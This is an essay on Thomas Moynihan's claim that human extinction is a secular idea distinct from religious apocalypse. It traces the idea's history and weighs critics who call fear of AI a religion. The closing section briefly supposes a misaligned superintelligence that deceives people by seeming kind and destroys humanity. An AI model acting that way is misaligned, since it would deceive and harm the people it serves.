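# Thomas Moynihan's argument that existential risk is a secular idea, not a religious one

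## What does Moynihan mean by saying that extinction is not apocalypse?

Thomas Moynihan is a British historian of ideas who studies how people came to think that humanity might end. His book *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020) argues that human extinction is a modern, secular idea, and that it means something different from the end of the world that religions foretell. The argument matters today because critics of people who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often accuse them of reviving an end-times religion.

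Moynihan began this work as a doctoral student at Oriel College, Oxford, where he wrote *The intellectual discovery of human extinction* (2019). He then worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom led, and later joined Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose *Thomas Moynihan* page lists him as a research affiliate. Tyler Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, a critical review of the book, called him the Oxford institute's "informal in-house historian". The book gives an intellectual lineage to research his own colleagues were doing, though that is not an objection to his argument.

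The book makes three main claims. The first is that the idea of human extinction is new. Moynihan thinks people could not form it for most of history. The second is that extinction and apocalypse are different ideas with different moral implications. The third and most ambitious is that the discovery of extinction is a centrepiece of modernity, because people learned from it that they alone are responsible for keeping human values in existence. Moynihan calls the duty to protect ethical agents "the imperative behind all imperatives", since there can be no ethical action without them. The first and third claims depend on the second, because there would have been little to discover if extinction were only Judgement Day without God.

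### The terms

*Eschatology* is teaching about how the world or history ends and what follows. An *apocalypse*, as Moynihan uses the word, is an end of the world that reveals or completes its moral order. *Millenarianism* is the belief that a perfected age is coming, often soon and after upheaval. The name comes from the thousand-year reign in the Book of Revelation. *Human extinction*, in Moynihan's strict sense, is the permanent end of humanity and its values in a universe that goes on without them.

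*Existential risk* is a broader term than *extinction*. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, the written companion to a podcast interview, gives two standard definitions. Bostrom's covers any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or would permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord's covers risks that "threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential". A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify under either definition, even if billions of people were still alive. Moynihan contrasts apocalypse with extinction, and that contrast does not automatically apply to lost potential.

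In everyday English an "apocalypse" is any enormous catastrophe, and extinction would obviously be one. Moynihan relies on the older sense, from a Greek word for unveiling. His thesis is partly true by definition, since nothing can be both an apocalypse and an extinction if the first must have a moral meaning and the second must lack one. The more substantive part of the thesis is a claim about what people in the past believed. Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, writes that the ancient mythologies contain no physical universe that carries on after humans, and no end of the world that is "totally meaningless". Historians can check that claim, and a single good counterexample would damage it.

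### Five points of contrast

| | Apocalypse | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Does the end have a moral meaning? | Yes: it reveals or completes a moral order | No: it reveals nothing |
| Does anything of value survive or return? | Yes: in an afterlife, in the gods or in a new creation | No: the loss is permanent |
| Does the universe continue without us? | Generally not | Yes |
| On what do people base the claim? | Prophecy | Forecasts that they can correct |
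| Can human action change the outcome? | No: God or fate has settled it | Often |

Moynihan distinguishes extinction from apocalypse mainly by moral meaning. In *The end of the world*, an essay in The Conversation drawn from his doctoral research, he describes Judgement Day as a reassurance to believers that the universe is ultimately in tune with justice, so that "Nothing was ever truly at stake." By contrast, he writes that extinction reveals "precisely nothing".

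The doctrine of apocalypse can reassure people even though it includes damnation, as Moynihan explains in the Futures Podcast's *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*. He grants that one strand of medieval Christianity was "entirely human hating", and that medieval cosmology put hell at the centre of the Earth. But hell was full of spirits who were there for a reason, and the medieval picture included no region of the universe where moral judgement was absent. The comfort, then, is that justice is done in the end, whoever suffers by it, and "doom" itself once meant judgement.

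Moynihan's case for calling extinction meaningless assumes that value depends on creatures like us, which not everyone will accept. It is close to a truism that nothing *humanly* meaningful would remain without humans, but Moynihan often goes further and says that meaning and morality themselves would end. He credits the Enlightenment with the insight that people make value through their dealings with one another. Anyone who thinks that the pleasure and pain of animals matter in their own right will disagree. Even if they are right, extinction still differs from apocalypse, because a world of contented animals would contain something good but no judgment on human history.

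Émile Torres, who has also written on the history of the idea of extinction, shares Moynihan's view of survival and return. Torres observed in Salon (2023) that Christians expect "not termination but transformation". On this view God's plan needs people, because without them the wrongs of history could not be righted or the righteous rewarded. Myths of cyclical destruction offer a different consolation, that the world comes back after it perishes. Many philosophers also assumed that nature eventually restores whatever it loses (the principle of plenitude), so even a purely physical disaster did not seem final to them.

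Whether the universe continues without us is a less reliable test for telling extinction from apocalypse. Hear This Idea quotes the book as saying that a continuing universe is "generally not a feature of apocalyptic narratives", which rightly allows for exceptions. Some modern extinction scenarios also fail the test. Moynihan's essay in The Conversation mentions that the Future of Humanity Institute examined physics experiments that might destroy the universe. Such an accident would leave nothing behind, but it would not be a Last Judgement. The continuing universe is therefore better taken as an illustration of Moynihan's point that nature does not care whether we exist.

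Prophecy and forecasting also differ in how people treat their errors. Moynihan told the Futures Podcast that prediction is "very good at noticing when it's wrong", whereas prophecy is not, and that most prophecies end up as visions of what people want to happen, or want to happen to people they dislike. This distinction concerns how someone holds a belief rather than what the belief is, so a person could accept a perfectly naturalistic account of extinction and still behave like a prophet, explaining away each date that passes. Extinction forecasts are also hard to check, because nobody would survive to record a correct one, and another year of survival is little evidence about a small annual risk. Forecasters mostly have to correct themselves on the facts behind the forecast, such as the orbit of a particular comet.

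Hear This Idea illustrates the fatalist attitude with Alexander Pope's *Essay on Man* (1733), in which God watches "with equal eye" as a hero dies or a sparrow falls. Pope compares people to lambs that play until the slaughter, and since they can neither know nor change their fate, they may as well enjoy the time they have. Extinction, as Moynihan understands it, is more like an accident that people might prevent. This is true of only some extinctions, since engineers might deflect a comet but could do nothing about a star exploding nearby. Nor is every religious warning fatalistic. In the Book of Jonah, the people of Nineveh repent and God spares them, although only one city is at stake, not the world.

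Moynihan sums this up by saying that apocalypse secures "a sense of an ending", while extinction anticipates "the ending of sense". The first phrase echoes *The Sense of an Ending* (1967), the critic Frank Kermode's study of fiction. Emergence Magazine's *Beginning with the End* describes Kermode's subject as the human wish to believe that time has a shape and that we occupy a privileged place in it. An apocalypse satisfies that wish by turning history into a story whose ending explains what came before. In the second phrase, the meaning of "sense" shifts from a feeling of closure to intelligibility, which disappears along with everyone who could make sense of anything.

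### Two endings

The Last Judgement in the Book of Revelation closely fits the apocalyptic column. The dead stand before a throne, books lie open, and each person answers for what they did. A new heaven and a new earth, without death or mourning, replace the first. The world as people know it ends, but justice is done and nothing is left unresolved. *A World Without Us*, an essay on plague fiction, quotes the scholar Lorenzo DiTommaso as saying that "there is no sequel" to such a salvation in the biblical worldview.

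Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) leaves almost everything unresolved. A plague kills humanity over the last years of the twenty-first century, until the narrator, Lionel Verney, is alone. The third volume, in Romantic Circles' online edition of *The Last Man*, opens by inviting the reader to hear the storm, the thunderbolt and the earthquake that ought to announce the last days of man. Verney then says, "No! none of these things accompanied our fall!" Humanity fell during a lovely spring, with birdsong, calm seas and plenty to eat. Later, after twenty-five days of solitude, he sits on a hill near Spoleto and watches untended cattle walk to their watering place. "Yes, this is the earth; there is no change," he reflects. When he tries to feed a young goat, the male charges him, and he picks up a rock to kill it but loses his nerve.

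Moynihan considers Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* the first proper depiction of a catastrophe in which other ecosystems outlast humanity: "Our end is not the end of the world." The literary scholar Olivia Murphy makes a similar point in the University of Sydney's *Mary Shelley's The Last Man is a prophecy of life in a global pandemic* (2020). Lord Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816) imagined the death of everything, including herbs and trees. In Shelley's novel, only people die out, and the other species flourish. The novel also includes an impostor prophet who promises his followers that the plague will spare them. Instead of admitting that his prophecy is wrong, he hides the infections among them, and he kills himself when the deception collapses.

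The novel fits Moynihan's distinction less neatly on moral meaning. Murphy describes Shelley's depopulated world as quickly becoming "a godless one", which fits many survivors' conduct better than Verney's. He decides against suicide because he does not see in the seasons "the hand of a blind power only". He wonders whether a hidden couple might have children who repopulate the Earth. In the closing sentence he sails off under the gaze of angels, the spirits of the dead and "the ever-open eye of the Supreme". One can read this as irony at the expense of a desperate man, since nothing in the plot rewards his faith. But if his faith is taken at face value, the universe outlives humanity and God watches it do so, which combines features of both extinction and apocalypse as Moynihan defines them.

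Verney is also still alive to write the book, so *The Last Man* stops just short of human extinction. Moynihan concedes that extinction is hard to portray in any story. He told the Futures Podcast that he could think of barely any films that show the world continuing after everyone is gone, and asked, "How do you narrativise the end of all narration?"

### What the contrast can support

Asked in an interview about the book what relation religious notions of apocalypse have to modern ideas of existential risk, Moynihan replied, "To be blunt, none." He qualified that answer in 2024, but at the time he explained it with a comparison from linguistics. "False friends" are words that look alike in two languages but mean different things, as with the German *Gift*, which means "poison". Moynihan said that apocalypse and extinction are false friends in the history of ideas, because they share dramatic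 imagery but are incompatible concepts.

Moynihan's comparison with English *gift* and German *Gift* is good, but it proves less than he wants. Both words come from a Germanic word for giving. The German word drifted from "something given" to "poison", though the old meaning survives in *Mitgift*, a dowry. Ideas with opposite associations might also share an ancestor.

There are at least three separate claims here: that apocalypse and extinction differ in content, that the modern idea did not descend from the religious one, and that fear of extinction is reasonable. Moynihan's "none" conflates the first two. In the interview, he observed that old stories of the world's end all involve either a cycle of return or a final judgement, and concluded that they have nothing to do with extinction. The observation is about content, but the conclusion sounds like a denial of any connection, including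 a historical one.

By itself, the contrast supports only the claim about the two ideas' content, and it supports that fairly well. Nobody who understood both ideas would mistake a meaningless, permanent disappearance for a day of judgement, even though the hard cases make some of the table's distinctions less clear.

Whether the idea of extinction descends from religious prophecy is a question for historical evidence about what the first people to write about extinction had read, and which assumptions they kept or rejected. A secular account of extinction can still draw on religious sources. Cameron (2012), in *Mary Shelley's Malthusian Objections*, calls *The Last Man* perhaps the first secular account of the future destruction of all humankind, but also lists the Book of Revelation among the sources Shelley used for her plague. Todeschini (2025) describes European writers around 1800 abandoning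 the frameworks of myth and theology for a secular and irreversible end, which could mean that they broke cleanly with religious ideas or that they altered them beyond recognition. The difference in meaning between extinction and apocalypse can't settle whether existential risk is, as the publisher Urbanomic says on its *X-Risk* page, "far from being a secular reprise" of religious prophecy.

Whether the idea of existential risk is secular or has religious roots does not settle whether the fear is reasonable. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He puts the chance from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims and conduct do not fit human interests and values, at about 1 in 10, and the chance from all natural causes together at about 1 in 10,000. Those estimates may be right, or they may be a hundred times too high. Checking them would require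 studying comets, viruses and computer systems rather than the meaning of the word "apocalypse".

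## When did people first think that humanity could end for good?

People have imagined the death of the whole human race for at least 2,500 years, but according to Moynihan, for most of that time they assumed that humans would come back. He dates the idea of a permanent end to the eighteenth century. Émile Torres, who has written a rival history, dates it to the nineteenth. The two also disagree about what made the idea possible. This matters more than the date for judging whether existential risk is a religious idea presented as a secular one, because Torres considers the decline of Christianity a main cause.

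### The principle of plenitude

Moynihan thinks one assumption kept people from seeing that humanity could end for good. He describes it in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, as "whatever can happen will happen." The historian Arthur Lovejoy named it the *principle of plenitude* in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). It implies that if a species can exist, nature will produce it at some point, and will do so again if it dies out. Moynihan argues on the Journal of the History of Ideas blog that this belief made extinction seem trivial. The ancient Greeks recorded plenty of fossils, but he finds nobody before the late seventeenth century who thought fossils were the remains of animals that had gone forever.

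The principle of plenitude, that whatever can happen will happen, doesn't by itself imply that humanity would return after dying out. Humanity has already happened, so the principle is true of us whether or not we return. A universe permanently empty of people also looks like a possibility, and if so it ought to come about sooner or later. In his timeline of the subject, Moynihan gives the stronger assumption that the ancient philosophers needed. They believed that nature leaves no "eternally wasted opportunities", where things or values could exist but never do again. This would mean that the cosmos always contains as much good as it can. People who believed that were treating a view about what ought to exist as a fact about what does, which is why Moynihan says that plenitude confuses fact with value.

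The Roman poet Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing, but he also believed that time eventually makes good every loss. In a passage that the Vatican Observatory quotes, he reasons that an endless supply of atoms must have formed other worlds, "with races of different men and different animals." If so, a disaster on one world would affect only that world.

### Moynihan's four phases

Moynihan calls the period up to 1600 the phase of "indestructible value". Around 360 BC, Plato described cataclysms that had wiped out earlier humanities, but he saw them as part of an eternal cycle.

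The period from 1600 to 1800 was one of "cosmic nonchalance". Astronomers accepted by then that the Earth was one planet among many and that suns and planets could perish, but they generally assumed that people lived on the other planets. Moynihan's essay in The Conversation describes a dinner party in the 1760s at which someone asked the French philosopher Denis Diderot whether humans would go extinct. Diderot said yes, but immediately added that the "biped animal who carries the name man" would evolve again after several million years. In 1750 a British astronomer had compared the loss of the whole Earth to everyday "Birth-Days or Mortalities", which trouble nobody for long. These men knew that catastrophes could happen, but they didn't think anything would be lost for good.

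Moynihan's third phase, "cosmic loneliness", runs from 1800 to 1950. In 1802 the German astronomer Wilhelm Olbers proposed that the asteroids between Mars and Jupiter were the ruins of a shattered planet. This troubled the political thinker William Godwin, because it meant that the creator had let part of his creation become "unoccupied". By 1854 the essayist Thomas de Quincey saw a gigantic skull in the Orion nebula, whereas Diderot's generation had believed the universe was full of people.

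Since about 1950, in the phase of "astronomical value", people have treated extinction as both a practical danger and an enormous loss. Nuclear weapons made it a matter of policy. In the 1960s the first searches for signals from other civilisations found none, and biologists began to insist that creatures like us need not evolve elsewhere. More depends on our survival if we are alone. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell stressed that a nuclear war could destroy humanity's entire future, and Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002.

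The phases overlap a good deal. In the 1830s the geologist Charles Lyell still thought that "the iguanodon might reappear in the woods", and Moynihan notes that many people in 1918 were still confident that something like humans would evolve again. His dates mostly mark when someone first rejected an assumption, which most people gave up much later, if at all.

### What the sciences contributed

Geologists showed that species can die out. Robert Hooke, the English polymath, wrote that earthquakes had left "divers Species of Creatures" "quite lost", which Moynihan considers the first unequivocal endorsement of the idea that species can go extinct. By 1800 the French naturalist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct prehistoric species. In 1778 another French naturalist, Georges Buffon, had already published the first experiment-based calculations of how long the Earth could support life,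 and concluded that it would eventually become permanently uninhabitable.

People who studied population taught others to think of humanity as a single total, which might fall to zero. In 1721, Montesquieu wrote about the human species dying out through infertility.

Probability theory gave people a way to reason about disasters that had never happened. Aristotle had claimed that people had already discovered everything useful, which gave them little reason to consider a danger that nobody had recorded. In 1773 the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated how likely a comet was to strike the Earth. Pierre-Simon Laplace added in 1796 that the chance of a collision is low but accumulates over time. If the chance in any one year is *p*, the chance of at least one collision in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At one in a million per year, the chance is about 63% over a million years. Yet Laplace did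 not see a collision as a permanent loss, because he was confident that civilisation would re-emerge afterwards.

Lyell had the same blind spot with fossils, and Moynihan uses him to argue that facts alone were not enough. People also had to separate fact from value, and he credits Immanuel Kant with completing that separation in 1781. Kant held that moral norms are rules by which we choose to bind ourselves, so we won't find them in nature. If so, there is no reason to expect nature to preserve the only creatures who follow them. In the late 1850s Lyell finally wrote in his notebooks that the law of extinction must be "the same for Man & Animals".

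The idea of permanent human extinction probably requires less philosophy than Moynihan claims. To believe that humanity could end for good, a person only has to doubt that nature guarantees our return. Someone who thinks that values are objective can doubt that too. The clearest eighteenth-century statement of the idea came eleven years before Kant's book, from an atheist who showed little interest in the autonomy of moral norms.

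### Torres's rival history

In Salon's *We're all gonna die!*, Torres distinguishes "weak" extinction, in which humanity disappears temporarily, from "strong" extinction, in which it disappears forever. The Greeks believed in the weak kind. Xenophanes, born around 570 BC, knew of marine fossils on Malta and Paros, and proposed that the Earth alternates between wet and dry phases. He thought that every wet phase drowns all humans, that humans re-emerge in the next dry phase, and that this cycle had already repeated infinitely many times and would continue. Empedocles and the Stoics proposed similar theories. All of them thought that humanity would inevitably go extinct, but never permanently.

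Torres argues that Christianity then made even weak extinction almost unthinkable for some 1,500 years. Christians believed that each human being is immortal, and since humanity is just the sum of all human beings, it must be immortal too. The idea of human extinction would therefore have seemed self-contradictory. But a Christian could accept that the last human body will die while every soul lives on, so the doctrine rules out the end of persons more clearly than the end of a biological species. Torres's other argument, that God's plan has a role for humanity to the very end, partly resolves this problem.

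On this account, two nineteenth-century developments made strong extinction thinkable and then believable. First, educated people in the West turned away from Christianity, which let them conceive of a permanent end. They still had no reason to expect one, just as nobody plans to ride a unicorn even though, as Torres points out, no law of biology forbids them. Then, in the 1850s, the second law of thermodynamics gave them a reason. Scientists concluded from it that the Sun would burn out, the Earth would freeze and the universe would reach a lifeless equilibrium, its "heat death". Earlier writers had proposed comets, pandemics and sunspots as causes of extinction, but they had little evidence and convinced few people.

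Torres also dates the fear of self-destruction slightly later than Moynihan does. Moynihan writes that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki transformed people's sense of their place in the cosmos. Torres finds that most people at first saw atomic bombs as just more powerful weapons, which might destroy civilisation but not the species. They changed their minds after the hydrogen bomb and the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which scattered radioactive particles around the globe.

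Moynihan and Torres both deny that the ancient cycles or the Christian apocalypse amounted to permanent extinction, and both think that people needed modern science to take it seriously. But Moynihan explains the change mainly by the collapse of plenitude. He barely credits the second law of thermodynamics, since he thinks heat death seemed too far off to worry anyone. Torres explains the change by secularization and physics. They disagree about dates partly because Moynihan looks for the first people to have the idea, while Torres is more interested in when it became common. But Torres also says that the idea in its strong sense did not appear in Western thought until the nineteenth century, a claim that one clear eighteenth-century text would refute.

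### The eighteenth-century texts

The best candidate for the first claim that humanity could end for good is in *The System of Nature* (1770) by Baron d'Holbach, who wrote prolifically against religion. D'Holbach argues that humans are a product of this planet in its present position, and that if the position changes, our species will "either be changed or will be obliged to disappear". He asks whether people, horses and fish are so necessary that nature could not "continue her eternal course" without them, and he mocks man for calling himself king of the universe.

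According to Moynihan's timeline, d'Holbach said that our species would "irreversibly disappear". This slightly overstates the text. D'Holbach doesn't call the loss irreversible in that chapter, and he offers transformation as an alternative to disappearance. He also doesn't say that other planets are empty, but argues that the inhabitants of Saturn or Venus could hardly resemble us, since people in different climates already differ so much. But he also thinks that the universe can never be in exactly the same state twice. If humans belong to one planet in one arrangement, and that arrangement will not recur, they are unlikely to return.

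Claude-Nicolas Le Cat, a French surgeon, came close to this idea twenty years earlier. He described cycles of "ruin and renovation" but was vague about whether humans would survive them. When a shocked reviewer asked whether the Earth would be "re-peopled", Le Cat replied that our buried remains would interest the inhabitants of the new world, "if there be any".

| Writer | Does humanity end? | Does it come back? |
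|---|---|---|
| Le Cat, 1750 | Probably | He leaves it open |
| Diderot, 1760s | Yes | Yes, after millions of years |
| D'Holbach, 1770 | It disappears or changes into something else | He implies that it doesn't |
| Buffon, 1778 | Yes, once the Earth is uninhabitable | Not on Earth |
| Laplace, 1796 | Civilisation does, after a comet strike | Yes |

Buffon is the hardest case for Torres to explain, because he gave a physical reason to expect human extinction about seventy years before physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics. Torres could reply that few people believed Buffon. To settle this, we would need to know whether Buffon thought anything like humanity would exist on other planets, and how seriously his readers took his forecast. On present evidence, Moynihan is right that a few people had the idea before 1800, but it became widespread only later, as Torres argues.

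Torres has the stronger argument about causes but dates the change to the wrong century. Religious authority, and not just a philosophical assumption about nature, stood in these writers' way. Le Cat's reviewer accused him of departing from orthodoxy. According to EBSCO's *Publication of Holbach's The System of Nature*, the French Catholic Church responded to d'Holbach by threatening to withdraw its financial support from the Crown. D'Holbach could picture a universe indifferent to humanity partly because he had given up belief in God, so secularization was already having this effect in at least one Paris salon a hundred years before Torres's date.

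### Galileo and Halley

Moynihan's essay in The Conversation gets some dates wrong. It says that Galileo declared in the 1660s that an uninhabited world is impossible, and that the astronomer Edmond Halley argued in 1753 that the inside of the Earth must be inhabited. Both men were dead by then. Galileo published his *Dialogues on the System of the World* in 1632 and died in 1642. Halley died in 1742. According to Bushell's *Magnetic Halley* (2023), he read his paper on the Earth's interior to the Royal Society in November 1691 and a longer version in January 1692. The correct dates strengthen Moynihan's argument, because they place Halley's confidence nearly sixty years before Le Cat's doubts rather than three years after them.

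Halley's paper fits Moynihan's story less well. In *An Account of the Cause of the Change of the Variation*, Halley suggested that the Earth contains smaller globes and that living things might occupy them, though he couldn't say "by what sort of Animals". He then admitted that he had added the inhabitants for readers who like "Arguments drawn from Final Causes", meaning arguments from what a thing is for. The paper is good evidence that many of his readers expected every part of creation to have a use, but weak evidence that Halley himself expected the globes to be inhabited. The words "unjust" and "unoccupied", which Moynihan attributes to him, don't appear in the paper and presumably come from somewhere else.

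Moynihan also credits Halley with the idea of a cycle of comet strikes after which human civilisation always recovers. In *Some Considerations about the Cause of the Universal Deluge*, Halley proposed in December 1694 that a comet had caused Noah's flood. A week later, on someone's advice, he moved the collision to a time "before the first Production of Man", which leaves no earlier civilisation to recover. He found consolation in the thought that such disasters might bury exhausted ground and leave fertile soil for whoever came next, but this doesn't imply that humans would return. He kept the papers out of print for about thirty years because he feared "the Censure of the Sacred Order".

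### How much depends on the definition?

Moynihan's claim that the idea of human extinction is new depends partly on his strict definition of extinction. Xenophanes and Diderot both described the death of every human being, and the definition excludes them only because they expected more humans later. That seems fair, since someone who expects humanity to return can still dread the deaths but has no reason to fear that human history will end for good.

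The part of the definition about values is harder to apply. D'Holbach doesn't mourn the human race; he uses its disappearance to criticize human vanity. If discovering extinction means seeing it as a tragedy, then the Romantic writers of the 1810s discovered it rather than d'Holbach, since Moynihan says people began to see it clearly as a tragedy in that decade. The date could be the sixth century BC if the idea only requires everyone to die, 1770 if the loss must be permanent, the 1810s if it must be seen as a tragedy, or the 1850s if scientists must have accepted the threat.

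Moynihan also says that the idea "did not, and could not, exist until a few centuries ago." The idea's absence from surviving texts can support "did not", at least for the mostly European authors he discusses. "Could not" is a much stronger claim, and his own timeline is evidence against it.

### The theologians

Moynihan describes the phase before 1600 as one in which people had "no ability to think of a possible world without minds." But under the same heading he reports that, around 1300, theologians such as William of Ockham conducted thought experiments about a possible world without human minds, though they believed God would never create one. These theologians could therefore think of such a world but had no reason to fear it.

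A new notion of possibility let people think that humanity could end for good. According to the principle of plenitude, whatever is possible happens at some time, so a thing that never happens was never possible. Around 1100 the Persian theologian al-Ghazali developed a different notion, in which something is possible if it is logically coherent, whether or not anyone has experienced it. Islamic and Christian philosophers later used this notion to discuss how God could have made the world differently. It allows for possibilities that are never realised, and if humans disappeared permanently, some possibilities might never be realised again.

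Moynihan traces a line from this new notion of possibility to the study of risk. In 1564 the Italian mathematician Gerolamo Cardano used it to treat each throw of the dice as one outcome among many, and so founded the science of probability that Lalande later applied to comets. Moynihan calls al-Ghazali's contribution "crucial" to all later thinking about unprecedented risks. The modern idea of existential risk therefore drew something important from theology. But it drew on arguments about what God could do, not prophecies about how the world will end, so it isn't a disguised apocalypse.

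### Harper and eugenics

Harper objects that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book, although eugenicists were among the most active writers on human extinction in the early twentieth century. Moynihan praises the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane for the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". Harper replies that in *Daedalus* (1923) Haldane imagined growing embryos outside the womb as a way to save civilisation from the fertility of its "less desirable members". The biologist Julian Huxley warned in the 1930s that without eugenics "Humanity will gradually destroy itself." In a national radio broadcast in 1931, the novelist Olaf Stapledon, whom Moynihan also admires, talked about humanity's eugenic futures and warned that a catastrophe might wipe humanity out.

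This damages Moynihan's larger story, in which discovering extinction helped humanity to grow up, but doesn't affect his dating of the idea or his distinction between extinction and apocalypse. Some of the people who took the discovery most seriously concluded that they should decide who had children. Moynihan notes in his timeline that fears of "degeneration" displaced fears of extinction after Darwin, but doesn't say what people proposed to do about degeneration. Harper calls the omission "obviously intentional" but doesn't prove it. He also describes Moynihan as thoughtful and modest, and doesn't allege a conspiracy.

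### Did Günther Anders get there first?

Günther Anders, a German philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, drew much the same contrast between extinction and apocalypse decades before Moynihan. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, an English translation of an essay from the nuclear age, Anders (2019) describes a "naked apocalypse" that consists of "mere downfall", with no kingdom of God to follow. Earlier generations expected that kingdom, he writes, and his own is the first to expect "nothing at all". In a 1957 text quoted in The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024), he writes that nobody will be left "to tell one nothingness from the other", which is very close to Moynihan's "ending of sense".

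Anders had already drawn this contrast before 2020. Torres acknowledges the precedent by using Anders's phrase as the title of the opening chapter in *Human Extinction* (2024), and Brewer notes in *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight* (2026) that philosophers of existential risk are only now rediscovering Anders. Moynihan's contribution is the long history. By that account, Anders was wrong to think that hardly anyone had conceived of an empty end before, apart from those who speculated about heat death. D'Holbach and Mary Shelley had done so without nuclear weapons or thermodynamics.

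Unlike Moynihan, Anders finds real similarities between the two kinds of ending. He says that the first Christians and the people of the nuclear age both believed they were living in a final period, and both had to explain why the end hadn't come yet. He also argues that Christianity helped make a final end thinkable. The Stoics believed that the universe burned and began again, so for them "end" meant the same as "beginning". Christian expectation turned history into a "one-way street" that excludes repetition. If Anders is right, Christians helped remove the cycles that had kept extinction from seeming permanent, which is hard to reconcile with Moynihan's claim that apocalypse and existential risk have no relation.

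## Does the argument answer critics who call fear of AI a religion?

Scholars compared AI with end-times religion before fear of AI was common, and they mostly had in mind people's hopes for AI. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008) compared popular science books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, he found people who feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to enter it in purified bodies. He was describing a hope rather than a fear of extinction, since in the modern version people copy their minds into machines and live for ever in a virtual world. Geraci and Robinson later restated the thesis, naming the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as writers whose claims "borrow their structure" from texts such as Revelation.

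Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends the comparison to fear of AI. Thelot lists six stages that most millenarian stories share: the world is soiled, a prophet warns of a cataclysm, trials follow, humanity's survival is at stake, a higher power intervenes, and utopia begins. In the AI version, people have imperfect bodies, and technologists promise superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Workers lose their jobs, a machine with the wrong goals threatens everyone, a few researchers work out how to align it, and an age of abundance follows. The machine resembles the Antichrist because it deceives people by seeming kind. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties."

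James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), focuses more on what people gain by predicting superintelligence. He points out that its loudest prophets are the people building it. By warning of extinction, they cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians" and draw attention away from present harms, such as software that monitors and fires warehouse workers.

Ben Landau-Taylor makes the historical case in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). Since the First World War, he argues, people in the West have always expected some technology to destroy civilisation, and AI is the latest. In the 1930s the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that aircraft would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later generations expected radioactive fallout, famine, the exhaustion of metals or nuclear winter. He says people give each apocalypse twenty or thirty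 years to arrive, then gradually lose interest without admitting that they were wrong.

These critics claim that the idea of an AI catastrophe descends from religion, that the story has the same shape as religious ones, that believers behave like devotees, and that such predictions have a bad track record. Moynihan wrote *X-Risk* as a history, not as a reply to these critics, and no prominent writer seems to have used it as one, so the rebuttal has to be drawn from his own words. It works well against the claim about descent and partly against the claim about shape, but it barely addresses the claims about conduct and track record.

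### Descent

Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that early thinkers who rejected religion, such as Lucretius and the medieval Arab poet al-Ma'arri, didn't grasp human extinction and its severity as we do. If the idea were just the apocalypse with God taken out, they should have. Al-Ma'arri is the better example, because he was a sceptic in a society that expected a Last Judgement. Moynihan concludes that atheism might be necessary for the modern idea but isn't sufficient. In *Human Extinction and the Pandemic Imaginary*, the anthropologist Christos Lynteris similarly warns that people who treat extinction as one more variant of the apocalypse can dismiss it as a "cultural relic" and overlook what is distinctly modern about it.

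Critics usually infer that fear of AI comes from religion because it resembles religion. In *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought* (2022), Ben Jones argues that texts influenced by religious apocalypse contain images of catastrophe, but a text can contain such images without having a religious source. His best example is a speech that President George W. Bush gave in October 2001. Two scholars saw the influence of the Book of Revelation in Bush's remark that terrorists might "burrow deeper into caves", but the Taliban did hide in caves, so the remark may have been literal.

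Jones proposes that scholars should claim a religious influence only where a secular thinker explicitly mentions apocalyptic texts, figures or ideas. Friedrich Engels meets this test because he praised Thomas Müntzer, an apocalyptic preacher of the Reformation. Some AI futurists come close to meeting it. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who imagined that merging with technology would fulfil "most of the promises of religions". But a person can warn that software with the wrong goals might kill people without drawing on any apocalyptic source. AP News' *AI Apocalypse?* (2025) compares the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to "a modern-day prophet", but the reporter chose that religious language.

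But the same rule counts against Moynihan's claim that apocalypse and existential risk have no relation at all. Jones says that we can't know whether religion influenced a writer who never mentions it, so a writer's silence doesn't show that it had no influence. Mary Shelley, who drew on Revelation for her plague, would probably count as a case of influence.

### Shape

Thelot's six stages fit the hopes for AI much better than the fears. The imperfect body at the start and the paradise at the end describe the hopes of people who want to live in machines. In Thelot's summary of the pessimists' scenario, superintelligence outwits us and destroys us all, so their story stops at the fourth stage. Thelot also writes that the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary" for paradise, but people who campaign against building superintelligence think it is neither. The pattern is also too broad,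 because it fits stories about real dangers. One of Thelot's examples of a rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, but asteroids do hit the Earth, and a story's familiar plot doesn't reduce that danger.

Moynihan's contrasts draw finer distinctions, such as between the prediction that a misaligned AI will kill everyone while the universe goes on and the prediction that an aligned AI will end death and conflict forever.

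| | Misaligned AI kills everyone | Aligned AI ends death and conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Does the end have a moral meaning? | No: people were merely in the way | Yes: history reaches its goal |
| Does anything of value survive or return? | No, unless one values the AI itself | Yes: people do, permanently |
| Does the universe continue without us? | Yes | No: we are still in it |
| On what do people base the claim? | Forecasts, if they accept correction | Forecasts, often mixed with hope |
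| Can human action change the outcome? | Yes | Yes |

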